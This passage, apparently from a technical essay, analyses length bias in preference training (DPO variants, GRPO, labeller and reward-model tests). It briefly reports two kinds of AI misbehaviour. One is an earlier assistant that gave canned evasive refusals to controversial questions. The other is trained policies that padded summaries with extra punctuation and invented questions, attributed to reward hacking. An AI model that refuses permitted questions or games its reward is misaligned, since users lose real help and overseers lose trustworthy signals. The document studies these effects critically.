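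The sum also does not distort the optimum. In the 55% example, the best implicit reward gap is 0.2 regardless of how many tokens the answers contain. A longer answer reaches a given reward with a smaller change per token. Any bias from the sum must therefore arise before training reaches the optimum, or in answers outside the data.

### SamPO: equal numbers of tokens

Lu and colleagues' remedy, SamPO, randomly samples as many tokens from the longer answer as the shorter one contains, and sums the log ratios of only those tokens. In the example with a ratio of 0.02, both answers then have a reward of 0.2.

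One experiment tested whether length matters in the loss by training Tulu 2 13B, an open model from 2023, separately on two subsets of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Each subset had 27,000 pairs, and the chosen answer was always longer in one and always shorter in the other. With DPO, the average score on five benchmarks was 51.0 after training on the long-chosen subset and 40.6 after training on the short-chosen one. The score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 37.9 to 6.0.

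The two subsets contain different pairs, so they might differ in quality as well as length. But SamPO, trained on the same short-chosen subset, averaged 49.7 and scored 33.9 on IFEval, so changing the loss prevented most of the damage. This is good evidence that unequal lengths can disrupt DPO, though it concerns accuracy and doesn't show that the sum makes answers longer.

Lu and colleagues measured answer length on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Tulu 2 13B averaged 262 tokens per answer before preference training. Training on the full dataset raised the average to 372 with DPO and 339 with SamPO, so SamPO added 77 tokens, 33 fewer than DPO. If SamPO eliminates the dependence on token counts, those 77 tokens come from something else, perhaps the labels. The length-controlled win rate, which estimates how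 often the judge would prefer the model's answer if both were equally long, rose from 15.0% with DPO to 17.6% with SamPO.

With a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, SamPO produced shorter conversational answers than DPO but longer summaries. Answers on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations, averaged 250 tokens after DPO and 113 after SamPO, while summaries of Reddit posts averaged 54 after DPO and 70 after SamPO. If SamPO only removed a bias towards length, it should not have made the summaries longer.

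### LD-DPO: less weight for the excess

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a different derivation. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probability of the chosen answer, π(y_w|x), and that of the rejected answer, π(y_l|x). The ratio of the two derivatives, ignoring sign, is

π(y_l|x) / π(y_w|x)

Each token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so longer answers usually have lower probabilities than shorter ones. The researchers conclude that when the chosen answer is longer, DPO therefore concentrates on making it more likely. When the rejected answer is longer, they think DPO concentrates on making that answer less likely, which need not make the chosen answer any more likely.

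Something is wrong with this reading. If each token has a probability of one half, a chosen answer of 200 tokens has a probability of 2^−200 and a rejected answer of 100 tokens has a probability of 2^−100. The rejected answer is then 2^100, or about 10^30, times more probable. Training could not work if it weighted one answer that much more heavily than the other.

Training never changes these probabilities by equal amounts. It adjusts the network's parameters, and the natural unit for their effect on an answer is the log of the answer's probability. Multiplying each derivative by the corresponding probability converts it to that unit, and the two derivatives then have exactly the same size. The gradient formula that Lu and colleagues give likewise puts the same weight on both log-probabilities. The ratio of 10^30 comes from the choice of variable, so it cannot explain verbosity, but the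 unequal numbers of tokens remain a possible explanation.

The proposed correction, LD-DPO, does not depend on this derivation. It leaves token probabilities unchanged up to the length of the shorter answer and raises the probability of each later token to a power α between 0 and 1, which multiplies its log probability by α. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores the excess tokens. If the same power applies to the reference model, then in the example with a log ratio of 0.02, setting α to 0.5 lowers the longer answer's reward from 0.4 to 0.3.

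Liu, Bai and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, starting each from both a basic SFT model and the developer's chat model. In all six cases, LD-DPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 8% to almost 40% shorter than DPO's, and its length-controlled win rate was higher. The comparison somewhat favors LD-DPO, because they tried a range of values for α but list a single setting for each rival method. The best values for the chat models ranged from 0.3 for Llama 2 to 0.6 for Qwen2, so the excess tokens evidently carried useful information too.

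LD-DPO's answers were also shorter than the starting model's in all six cases, which would not necessarily happen if the correction only cancelled a bias in DPO.

A further experiment on the Llama 3 8B chat model conflicts with the simple account of token counts. DPO's answers averaged 393 tokens and LD-DPO's 308. When the researchers applied α only to chosen answers, the average was 352, as one would expect if long chosen answers cause verbosity. But applying it only to rejected answers gave an average of 351, even though this weakens the push against long rejected answers and so should allow longer output. The researchers suggest that it redirects training towards the shorter chosen answer, but they do not test this explanation separately.

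### SimPO: averaging over tokens

A more radical change is to score an answer by its average token. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model and define the reward as

(β / |y|) log π(y|x)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. The loss also requires the chosen answer to lead by a margin γ. The researchers' recommended β is between 2 and 2.5, but these values are not comparable with DPO's because the reward is an average and no KL penalty is involved.

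Without a reference model, it is hard to avoid dividing each answer's log-probability by its length. Suppose one answer has 100 tokens, the other has 200, and every token has a log-probability of −1. The totals are −100 and −200, so the long answer starts 100 behind. If it is the chosen answer, training has to raise its probability enormously to put it ahead. With averages, both answers start at −1. DPO has less of this problem because its implicit rewards start at zero regardless of length.

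An ablation, which removes one component and repeats the training, supports the argument. Without the division, SimPO's length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for a Mistral 7B model trained from a basic SFT model, and from 32.1% to 19.1% for Mistral's chat model. The models trained without the division produced long, repetitive text. On training pairs where the chosen answer was shorter, they ranked the rejected answer higher. CPO, an existing method that also uses the summed log-probability without a reference model, produced answers about 50% longer on average than SimPO's.

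Meng and colleagues also measured the correlation between the length of answers in a held-out set and their average log-probability. It was 0.82 for SimPO without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. Although DPO's correlation was higher than full SimPO's, its answers were about as long or slightly shorter, according to a footnote, so a model can assign higher average probabilities to long answers in a dataset without writing such answers itself.

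Averaging doesn't reliably keep answer length steady either. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO shortened the answers of Llama 3 8B Instruct by 4% and lengthened those of Gemma 2 9B by 17%. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO on the HH-RLHF conversations, answers shrank to an average of 15 tokens. In one case the model replied "Sure!" where the preferred answer offered to provide links. Its summaries of Reddit posts averaged 32 tokens, and some were ungrammatical.

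### REFA: how averaging could shorten poor answers

*REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation for such terse answers. Later tokens are often easier to predict than earlier ones because more of the text is already fixed, so the researchers conjecture that the average uncertainty per token falls as the answer gets longer, for at least some coherent answers.

Suppose the first 100 tokens of a rejected answer have an average log-probability of −1.2 and the next 100 have an average of −0.8. The answer's score is the average over all 200 tokens, −1.0, but it would fall to −1.2 if the answer ended after the first 100. Since training aims to lower the scores of rejected answers, the researchers argue that a model can reduce the loss by learning to end poor answers early, without learning what made them poor.

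Training on a fixed dataset cannot shorten a rejected answer. It can only change the probabilities the model assigns to that answer's tokens. This can still encourage early stopping, because raising the probability of the end token halfway through a rejected answer takes probability away from the token that actually follows, which lowers the answer's score. But the same change would also lower the scores of chosen answers unless the model can tell chosen from rejected answers at that point, and a model that can do this has learned something about quality.

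Gupta and colleagues support the conjecture with a plot showing that, for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, longer answers in UltraFeedback have lower average uncertainty. Comparing different answers is an imperfect substitute for cutting one answer at different points, because the short answers may come from different kinds of prompts than the long ones. The shortcut is plausible, but the plot doesn't show that models use it.

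Their method, REFA, keeps the average and adds a penalty on the end token. For each answer the penalty is

λ × P(end token at |y|) × (target length − |y|)

or zero if the answer already reaches the target. The target is the length of the longest answer to the same prompt, and λ sets the strength. An answer of 100 tokens whose longest rival has 200 incurs a penalty proportional to the missing 100. The sum includes chosen answers as well as rejected ones, so REFA also discourages the model from ending a good answer because somebody else wrote a longer one. As one would expect, the average length rose with λ.

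In the team's main run, Llama 3 8B Instruct went through three rounds of training on freshly sampled answers. From the first round to the third, its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 38.7% to 60.3%, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 37.4% to 52.2%. The gap between the two rates grew from about 1 point to 8, which suggests that length contributed to the later gains in the raw rate.

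A different penalty on the end token can shorten answers instead. One version rewards the model for being more certain to end where the training answer ends. Another sets a length budget. With a budget of 256 tokens, the average length moved towards 256 as the penalty grew stronger. Both versions had their best length-controlled win rate at a moderate strength.

### GRPO's division by answer length

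A verifiable reward can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever their length. Yet responses grew steadily longer as DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. Observers often took the growth as a sign of improving reasoning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) traces part of the growth to a division in the GRPO loss. Lengths in such experiments include both the written-out reasoning and the final answer.

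In GRPO, all tokens of an answer share one group-relative score, called the advantage. The loss sums the token terms for each answer, divides by the answer's length and averages over the group. If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens both have an advantage of −1, each token receives −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. Training therefore discourages each token of the long wrong answer only a tenth as strongly. For correct answers of the same lengths with an advantage of 1, each token receives 0.01 in the short answer and 0.001 in the long one, so training favours brevity.

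The researchers' correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), divides by a constant such as the maximum number of tokens. If the maximum is 1,000, every token in both wrong answers receives −0.001. The justification comes from the gradient of the expected reward, which multiplies each answer's advantage by the gradient of its log-probability. That log-probability is a sum over tokens, and the derivation never divides it by the answer's length.

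Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the scores in each group. In a group of eight answers, the standard deviation is 0.5 if four are correct and 0.33 if only one is, so dividing by it gives the harder question about 1.5 times as much weight as the easier one.

Some implementations of PPO have the same problem as GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined five public ones and found that all of them divided by response length, although the PPO formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every text fills a context of the same size, so the division makes no difference.

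To test the correction, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on mathematics problems with each algorithm. Responses initially grew longer under both as the reward rose, but once the reward began to level off, they kept growing only under GRPO. Wrong answers on the test benchmarks were substantially shorter under Dr. GRPO. A Llama 3.2 3B model with extra mathematical pretraining behaved similarly. The experiments support the argument, but they don't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once. The early growth under Dr. GRPO needs another explanation, perhaps that longer reasoning solved more problems.

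### Disagreement over the correction

Because the division favours short correct answers and long wrong ones, its net effect is hard to predict. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that training only on correct samples would favour shorter responses, and training only on wrong ones longer responses. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement learning techniques, says the division may bias models towards brevity. This bias was a problem for *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), which trained a vision model to list the objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter outputs were more likely to have a positive advantage, so the division pushed the model to list fewer objects.

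*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that high accuracy makes responses shorter and low accuracy makes them longer, but calls the effect in GRPO "not very significant" because correct and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. The advantages in a group do sum to zero. For example, when seven of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65. The paper finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that applies clipping to whole responses.

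Another alternative is DAPO, a variant of GRPO that divides by the total number of tokens in all the answers in a group. Every token in a group then counts equally, as in Dr. GRPO, although the divisor still varies between groups. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a medical reasoning model, was trained with this version so that long answers would not be penalized too little.

*What Broke & Why* blames growing answers on averaging over all tokens and recommends averaging within each answer first, which uses the division by length that Dr. GRPO removes. The paper is right that averaging over all tokens gives a long answer more influence on the update than a short one. But it also says that this averaging spreads penalties thinly over long wrong answers, when the arithmetic above shows that dividing by each answer's own length is the cause. The recommended change may still have helped in practice, since it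 strengthens the preference for short correct answers.

*Balanced Aggregation* (2026) identifies problems with both weighting tokens equally and weighting answers equally. Suppose a group has four correct answers of 100 tokens each and four wrong ones of 300, with advantages of 1 and −1. Weighting tokens equally gives the wrong answers 75% of the weight in the update. Weighting answers equally reduces this to 50%, but each token in a long answer then counts for less than one in a short answer. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that Dr. GRPO reduces bias but makes updates noisier.

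Software settings also complicate comparisons. TRL, a widely used training library, offers Dr. GRPO's loss as an option. *ENIGMA* (2025) used that loss with a fixed divisor but still divided by the spread of scores, so it applied only half of the original correction.

### From direction to size

Even where a derivation gives the right direction, it does not give the size of the effect. For example, three teams trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO and measured its answers on AlpacaEval 2. Lu and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, and the average answer length went from 421 tokens to 422. Liu, Bai and colleagues used the same dataset, and the average rose 21%, from 326 to 393. Meng and colleagues had the model write new answers to the UltraFeedback prompts, trained on pairs of those, and found that its answers became 3% shorter. The different starting lengths suggest that the teams also generated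 their test answers under different settings.

The same trained model can write longer answers to some questions and shorter answers to others. In experiments by Liu, Bai and colleagues, Qwen2 7B Instruct wrote 17% more on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO and 11% less on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories. A formula that counts the tokens in the training pairs doesn't explain the difference. The training loss affects the length of a new answer only through what the network generalises from the training answers.

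## What human and AI judges reward

A trained model generalises from the answers in its preference pairs, so it matters which ones the judges chose. Before fitting a reward model, researchers can count how often judges pick the longer answer and test whether changing the judges' instructions changes the count. A high count alone doesn't establish length bias, since the longer answers may also be better.

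### How often people chose the longer summary

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) contains some of the most detailed measurements of human labels. The researchers trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts, using human comparisons, a reward model and PPO. Because they expected length to be a complication, they kept only posts whose writers had added a summary of 24 to 48 tokens, and they defined the task as writing the best possible summary in fewer than 48. Even within this narrow range, the models learned to write longer summaries than the posts' writers had, and labellers preferred them.

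The instructions listed six qualities, with more weight on the earlier ones: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. Conciseness came fifth, so a labeller who followed the list would accept some extra words if they gave a better account of the post.

The researchers also tested how well simple rules, such as "pick the longer summary", predict the labellers' choices. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model, so a better model that also wrote longer summaries could not distort the result. The last column below uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert each rate into a reward gap.

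| Source of both summaries | Labellers chose the longer one | Implied reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, 1.3 billion parameters, Reddit posts | 54.4% | 0.18 |
| SFT model, 6.7 billion parameters, Reddit posts | 56.9% | 0.28 |
| The larger model after RLHF, Reddit posts | 55.8% | 0.23 |
| SFT model, 6.7 billion parameters, news articles | 62.4% | 0.51 |

The Reddit rates are close to the 55% in the earlier example, although these pairs differ in quality as well as length. The rates are more substantial than they seem, because two labellers agreed with each other on only 60% to 71% of such pairs. ROUGE, a standard automatic measure of how much a summary overlaps with a reference text, predicted the labellers' choices no better than length did overall.

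Inattention probably doesn't explain the labellers' preference for longer summaries. The researchers trained them, gave them feedback and had them write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post. When the researchers judged pairs of summaries from the smaller SFT model, they chose the longer one 55.5% of the time. The standard error is 4.3 points, so their true rate could be 50%. Still, nothing suggests that the hired labellers cared more about length than the researchers who wrote their instructions.

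### The length-control calculation

To find out how much of their models' success came from length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the labellers' choices. It had two inputs: which models wrote the two summaries, and the log of the ratio of their lengths. A regression of this kind adds one term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(q_A − q_B + c ln(length_A / length_B))

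Each model has a score q, and c measures how strongly the choices depend on relative length. If two summaries are equally long, their length ratio is 1, so its log is zero and the last term disappears. The researchers set the log to zero for every comparison and calculated the resulting probability.

Suppose a model's summaries are 20% longer than the reference summaries and win 70% of comparisons. That win rate corresponds to a total of 0.85 inside the brackets. If c is 1.25, length accounts for 1.25 × ln 1.2, or 0.23, of that total. The remaining 0.62 corresponds to a length-controlled win rate of 65%.

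The values of c and the 20% are invented, but the result is similar in size to the real one. Controlling for length lowered the trained models' win rate against the reference summaries by about five percentage points, but the larger model still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of the gap between that model and an SFT model of the same size.

The calculation can overcorrect for length. A longer summary may win because it includes an important fact that the shorter one leaves out, and the regression counts that win as an effect of length. The estimate therefore describes how summaries of equal length would compare, not which of the original wins were deserved. The regression also uses one value of c for every model, although an extra sentence may be worth more from one model than from another.

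### Judging a summary against its own budget

A year later OpenAI changed the question it asked labellers. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) trained models to summarise novels. A model first summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. The researchers were concerned that labellers would prefer longer summaries and that the models would then write up to the token limit, which was 128 for a passage and 384 at the higher levels.

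They therefore told labellers to treat each summary's length as the limit its writer had been given. If summary A had 100 tokens and summary B had 200, labellers were to choose the one that made better use of its limit, so B could no longer win just by containing more. Under the 2020 guidelines for rating coverage, a summary lost points for leaving out important information. Under the new guidelines, it also lost points for including unnecessary small details.

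Wu and colleagues report, without giving a figure, that length had an insignificant effect on summary quality, so they did not need to control for it statistically. The models did not often reach their length limits.

Many of the labellers had also worked on the 2020 study, so a different workforce is unlikely to explain the contrast. But the texts, the models and the length limits all changed along with the instruction. People who wrote example summaries for supervised training were also given a range of suggested lengths, so the models were trained on several lengths before any comparisons took place. A clean test would have had labellers judge the same pairs under both instructions. The results are consistent with much of the preference for length coming from the question labellers were asked, but they don't prove it.

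Under the budget instruction, summary B gets no credit for its extra 100 tokens, even if they add something readers want, when each token is as well used as in summary A. Training on such labels teaches a model to use a given length well and leaves the choice of length to the developer. That works for summaries with a set limit, but an assistant has to decide how long an answer each question needs.

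### RLAIF and RLHF compared

Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels, controlling for length. Their summarization experiment used Reddit posts and human comparisons from the 2020 study. They trained one policy on those human labels and another on labels from an AI judge, PaLM 2 Large. Human evaluators ranked summaries from both policies and the SFT model, with no ties allowed, and didn't know how the researchers would later adjust for length.

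Summaries averaged 132 characters for the SFT model, 161 for the RLHF policy (22% longer) and 164 for the RLAIF policy (24% longer). For each pair of models, the researchers used a similar logistic regression to estimate the win rate at equal length.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF against SFT | 73% | 61% |
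| Summaries: RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF against SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF against SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF against RLHF | 52% | 50% |

The paper's main conclusion still holds after adjusting for length, since RLAIF and RLHF remain close to each other. But their lead over the SFT model on summaries shrank by more than half. RLAIF's win rate fell from 71% to 59%, and RLHF's from 73% to 61%, where 50% is an even split. In helpful dialogue, the win rates fell by only 2 or 3 points.

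The same figures roughly show how strongly evaluators responded to length. If the average lengths are typical of individual pairs, the fall from 71% to 59% implies that a summary 10% longer than the alternative would win about 55% of comparisons that would otherwise be even. For a 132-character text, 10% is two or three words.

On a third dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither RLHF nor RLAIF improved meaningfully on the SFT model after a correction for length, and the researchers left it out of their main results. In conversations designed to test harmlessness, where evaluators rated each answer on its own, the correction instead raised the share of harmless answers, from 76% to 78% for RLHF and from 88% to 91% for RLAIF. The effect of length on human judgements evidently depends on what the judges are looking for.

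Lee and colleagues call their method imperfect because it relies on the regression having learned the true relation between length and preference. They suggest that adding a training loss to keep all the policies at a similar length would be better.

Some of the added length was clearly useless. Summaries from both trained policies often ended in extra full stops or spaces. The researchers attributed these to possible reward hacking and deleted them before the human evaluation. Several RLAIF summaries also ended with "How do I get over this?" when the original post had conveyed no such question.

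### Measuring an AI judge's length bias

The two policies wrote summaries of nearly the same length, 161 and 164 characters, which suggests that the AI and human labels encouraged length to about the same degree. This evidence is indirect, because the two reward models started from different checkpoints and the researchers chose each final policy from four candidates partly by how often an AI judge preferred its summaries to the SFT model's. If that judge favoured long summaries, this selection could have lengthened the RLHF policy's summaries too, even though its reward came from human labels.

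A direct test of an AI judge's length bias would count how often it chose the longer answer when people preferred the shorter one. Lee and colleagues don't report this. With their best prompt, the judge agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs, after they had removed pairs where the human labeller was unsure. Human labellers agreed with each other on about 73% to 77% of pairs in the same dataset, so the AI judge looks as reliable as a person.

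An AI judge can have a strong length bias even if it usually agrees with people. Suppose people choose the longer summary in 55 of 100 pairs and the AI judge disagrees with them in 22, so agreement is 78%. If people choose the shorter summary in all 22, the AI judge chooses the longer one in 77 pairs overall, but if people choose the longer summary in all 22, the AI judge chooses the longer one in only 33. If the AI judge chooses the longer summary in 16 of the disagreements and the shorter in 6, it chooses the longer one in 65 pairs overall, compared with 55 for people. Anyone who uses AI labels can count the disagreements in each direction on a sample that people have also labelled.

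A judge that matched people exactly in this count could still share their bias. The test measures how two judges differ, so deciding which one is right requires other evidence.

The judge's instructions may also affect length. Lee and colleagues trained two RLAIF policies, one on labels from a brief prompt and one on labels from the detailed prompt with written reasoning. Evaluators preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after controlling for length. The drop suggests that the second policy wrote slightly longer summaries, perhaps because the detailed prompt asks about coverage, but the prompts also differed in other ways.

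Direct RLAIF's lead over ordinary RLAIF also shrinks after controlling for length. With the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge, its summaries won 60% of comparisons before the adjustment and 56% after. If evaluators favoured length here as they did elsewhere, direct RLAIF produced longer summaries, which may be because its judge scores each summary alone.

PaLM 2 dates from 2023, so these results may not hold for the judges that developers use in 2026. In the REFA experiments from late 2024, the gap between raw and length-controlled win rates grew, which suggests that a different AI judge also favoured longer answers.

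### When the labels favour short refusals

Judges can also prefer short answers. Before its work on constitutional AI, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless of two answers to a harmful prompt. Canned replies such as "I can't answer that" did well because they carry no risk. Bai and colleagues write that their earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions for this reason, and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable message.

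The constitutional AI study changed the instruction for its human evaluations, telling crowdworkers that if two answers were equally harmless, they should choose the one that engaged with the request and explained its objection. The comparison system was trained by RLHF to be both helpful and harmless, using a reward model trained on labels collected under the old instruction. Its harmlessness rating under the new instruction declined as training went on. The researchers suspect that it was becoming more evasive, which its reward model scored highly but the new evaluators did not. They had also switched to a different supplier of crowdworkers, so the instruction may not account for the whole change.

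The constitutional AI system was almost never evasive. Its main results are ratings from crowdworkers' comparisons and don't include average response lengths, so the effect on length has to be inferred from examples. The canned refusal has four words, while the revised answer to a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi uses 25 to object on grounds of privacy and warn of legal trouble. Replacing canned refusals with explanations like this would make answers to harmful prompts several times longer, and most of that length would be useful to someone who wants to know why the assistant declined.

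The reassurance that overtrained models added is harder to defend. In one printed example, a user asks whether white people are superior to other races. In the first 34 words of its 98-word answer, the model rejects the idea, affirms that all humans are equal and describes the harm that racism does. In the other 64, it tells the user that it is normal to wonder, repeats that everyone has equal value, assures the user of their own worth and offers to listen. The AI judge compared answers only for harmlessness. Kind words rarely make an answer more harmful, so its comparison gave little basis for penalising them, however much they lengthened the answer.

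### When preferring the longer answer is correct

If a longer answer contains a fact that the user needs and a shorter one doesn't, a judge should prefer the longer one. Length bias is the part of a judge's preference for longer answers that would remain if the extra words added nothing.

Several results from the 2020 study suggest that labellers rewarded useful content. On a seven-point scale, they rated the RLHF summaries higher than the SFT model's for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality, with the largest gain in coverage. They gave the larger RLHF model's summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the SFT model of the same size. Summaries were limited to 48 tokens, which left little room for padding, and a few more words could easily add another fact about the situation.

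Stiennon and colleagues examined a surprising preference among labellers, who rated the first three sentences of news articles at 6.23 out of 7 on average and the reference summaries at 5.54. The three sentences were about 50% longer, and the researchers used a regression to estimate that they would have scored 5.68 at the same length as the reference. By that estimate, about four fifths of the gap is associated with length, which could look like a clear case of bias.

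The researchers then read 143 of these comparisons. In 20 of them, labellers had preferred the three sentences to the reference summary by at least three points. Thirteen of those summaries omitted a key point, often because they were written for readers who had already seen the headline, and ten contained information not in the article. The researchers concluded that the labellers' judgements were reasonable. The regression could not detect these faults because it used only the length of each text.

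The value of extra length also depended on which model wrote the summary. For news summaries by the larger RLHF model, each additional 100 characters was associated with a rise of 0.87 points. For a pretrained model of the same size, prompted only with example summaries, the rise was 0.30. If labellers had rewarded length for its own sake, the two increases should have been about equal. The comparison is rough, because summary lengths within each model varied by only about 30 characters and longer summaries may belong to articles that are easier to summarise.

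Other evidence suggests that some bias towards length remains. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve existing summaries with small edits, then asked different labellers to compare each edited version with the original. The second group preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time when it was longer and 76.2% when it was shorter. If both kinds of edit improved the summaries equally, these rates imply that labellers would choose the longer of two equally good summaries about 61% of the time. Additions may have helped more than cuts, in which case the bias is smaller.

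Accuracy can also suffer when judges reward coverage. In one post, a bride was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother, who had left when she was 14. A 26-word summary described doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party, while a 14-word summary mentioned only her fear that she would cry and offend her future mother-in-law. The researchers considered the longer summary inaccurate, because she never said she doubted whether to try on dresses, and the shorter one accurate but too narrow. Four labellers chose the longer summary and three chose the shorter. The researchers selected this pair to illustrate the conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it doesn't show how often that conflict occurs.

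Labels can also encourage excessive length even when every choice is correct. If a task limits summaries to 48 tokens, the longer summary may be better in most pairs, but a reward model that learns "longer is better" from those pairs may still favor length when the policy can write 200 tokens.

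## What reward models learn about length

Researchers test a trained reward model for length bias either by scoring many answers and correlating the scores with the lengths, or by rewriting one answer to be longer or shorter and seeing how its score changes. The two tests can give opposite results for the same reward model.

### Correlating scores with length

*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) is an early example of the correlation test. The researchers sampled 4,000 answers from an SFT model, scored them with a reward model trained on HH-RLHF conversations, and plotted score against length. Longer answers tended to score higher. The paper treats this as a bias, since length alone should not decide how helpful or harmless an answer is. But the plot could look the same if the longer answers were more helpful and the reward model scored them accordingly.

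Mixing answers to different prompts can also make a reward model appear to favor length when it doesn't. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score gaps between answers to the same prompt, so a reward model could add 5 points to every answer to an essay question and none to any answer to a factual question without changing its predictions. Essays are longer, so score and length would correlate across the whole collection, even if length made no difference between two essays on the same subject.

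*One Bias After Another* measured both kinds of correlation for five reward models on AlpacaEval prompts. The correlation averaged 0.316 in absolute size across all prompts together and 0.10 among 64 answers to the same prompt. The smaller figure is the relevant one for best-of-n selection, which generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. GRPO also compares answers only within a prompt.

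Reducing the overall correlation between reward and length can leave the correlation among answers to the same prompt intact. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) describes a method that estimates how reward rises with length across many answers and subtracts the trend. One version raised the scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points on RewardBench, a test of how often they pick the better answer, which suggests that length bias was common in 2024. On the five reward models in *One Bias After Another*, the method cut the overall correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the correlation within prompts rose slightly, to 0.12.

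### Rewriting one answer

Because a reward model can score any text, researchers can test the effect of length by rewriting an answer and comparing the two scores. If the versions differ only in length, any difference in score is due to length. A correlation between length and score cannot show this, even among answers to the same prompt, because answers that happen to differ in length also differ in content.

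Rewriting often changes more than researchers intend. In an example from *RATE* (2024), GPT-4o had to change whether a text began with a vowel and leave everything else alone. One text began with a vowel, contained typing errors and scored −7.6. The rewrite did not begin with a vowel and scored −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the errors. When it rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the first letter had made no difference. RATE therefore compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, since both have the same accidental corrections.

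*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses two AI judges to rate each rewrite from 1 to 10 on how well it changes the intended property and preserves the rest of the answer.

Length is harder to isolate than an answer's first letter, because the words that lengthen an answer may repeat a point, explain a step or add background. A rewriting experiment can show that one kind of lengthening changes the score, but other kinds may affect it differently. For example, a reward model that penalises repetition may still reward extra explanation.

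### Newer reward models can penalise long answers

The school mathematics test described earlier, from *One Bias After Another*, uses problems from a set called GSM8K. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 100 solutions to each problem. The researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution, then asked the same model to make the correct one much more verbose while keeping its answer. They counted how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last two columns show the results after a correction explained below.

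| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Concise, after correction | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

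The comparison keeps the question, the incorrect solution and the correct solution's final answer fixed, but the explanation changes because the rewriting prompt asks for more detail in each step and for additional context. Incorrect solutions averaged 184 words, concise correct ones 171 and verbose correct ones 477. The researchers checked the answers in the original solutions but don't describe checking the rewrites, so some of the lost accuracy could come from mistakes introduced in rewriting.

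Only DeBERTa, from 2023, did better when the correct solution was verbose. The four newer models lost between 7.5 and 25 percentage points. Scoring padded answers lower is reasonable in itself, and the researchers object only when verbosity makes a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

They attribute the reversal to the newer models' training data, which developers had curated to remove a preference for long answers. The experiment did not test this explanation, since it included no matching reward models trained on uncurated data. The underlying language model also seems to matter, because the three Skywork models share a training procedure but lost different amounts.

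A correlation test would have missed the penalty for verbose solutions. On RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark that covers chat, safety and reasoning, scores rose with length for all four newer models, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.47. AllenAI-Llama-8B, which penalised verbose solutions the most, had a correlation of 0.37. Both results could be true, since a reward model could favour length in conversation and penalise it in arithmetic. The benchmark's longer answers may also be better, or may respond to prompts that get higher scores in general.

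Even in arithmetic, ordinary differences in length hardly affected the newer models' scores. Among 64 solutions to the same GSM8K question, the correlation between score and length was between −0.02 and 0.03 for all four models. The penalty appeared when rewriting made a solution nearly three times as long, so it may apply only to unusually long solutions or to the kind of text that the rewriting added.

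### Removing the length direction

The correction in the table changes the reward model's internal representation of an answer. Just before the final scoring step, a reward model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over verbose correct solutions and over concise ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction p that separates verbose solutions from concise ones. They then replaced each h with

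h − (p · h) p

If h were (3, 4) and p were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4), which is h without its component along p.

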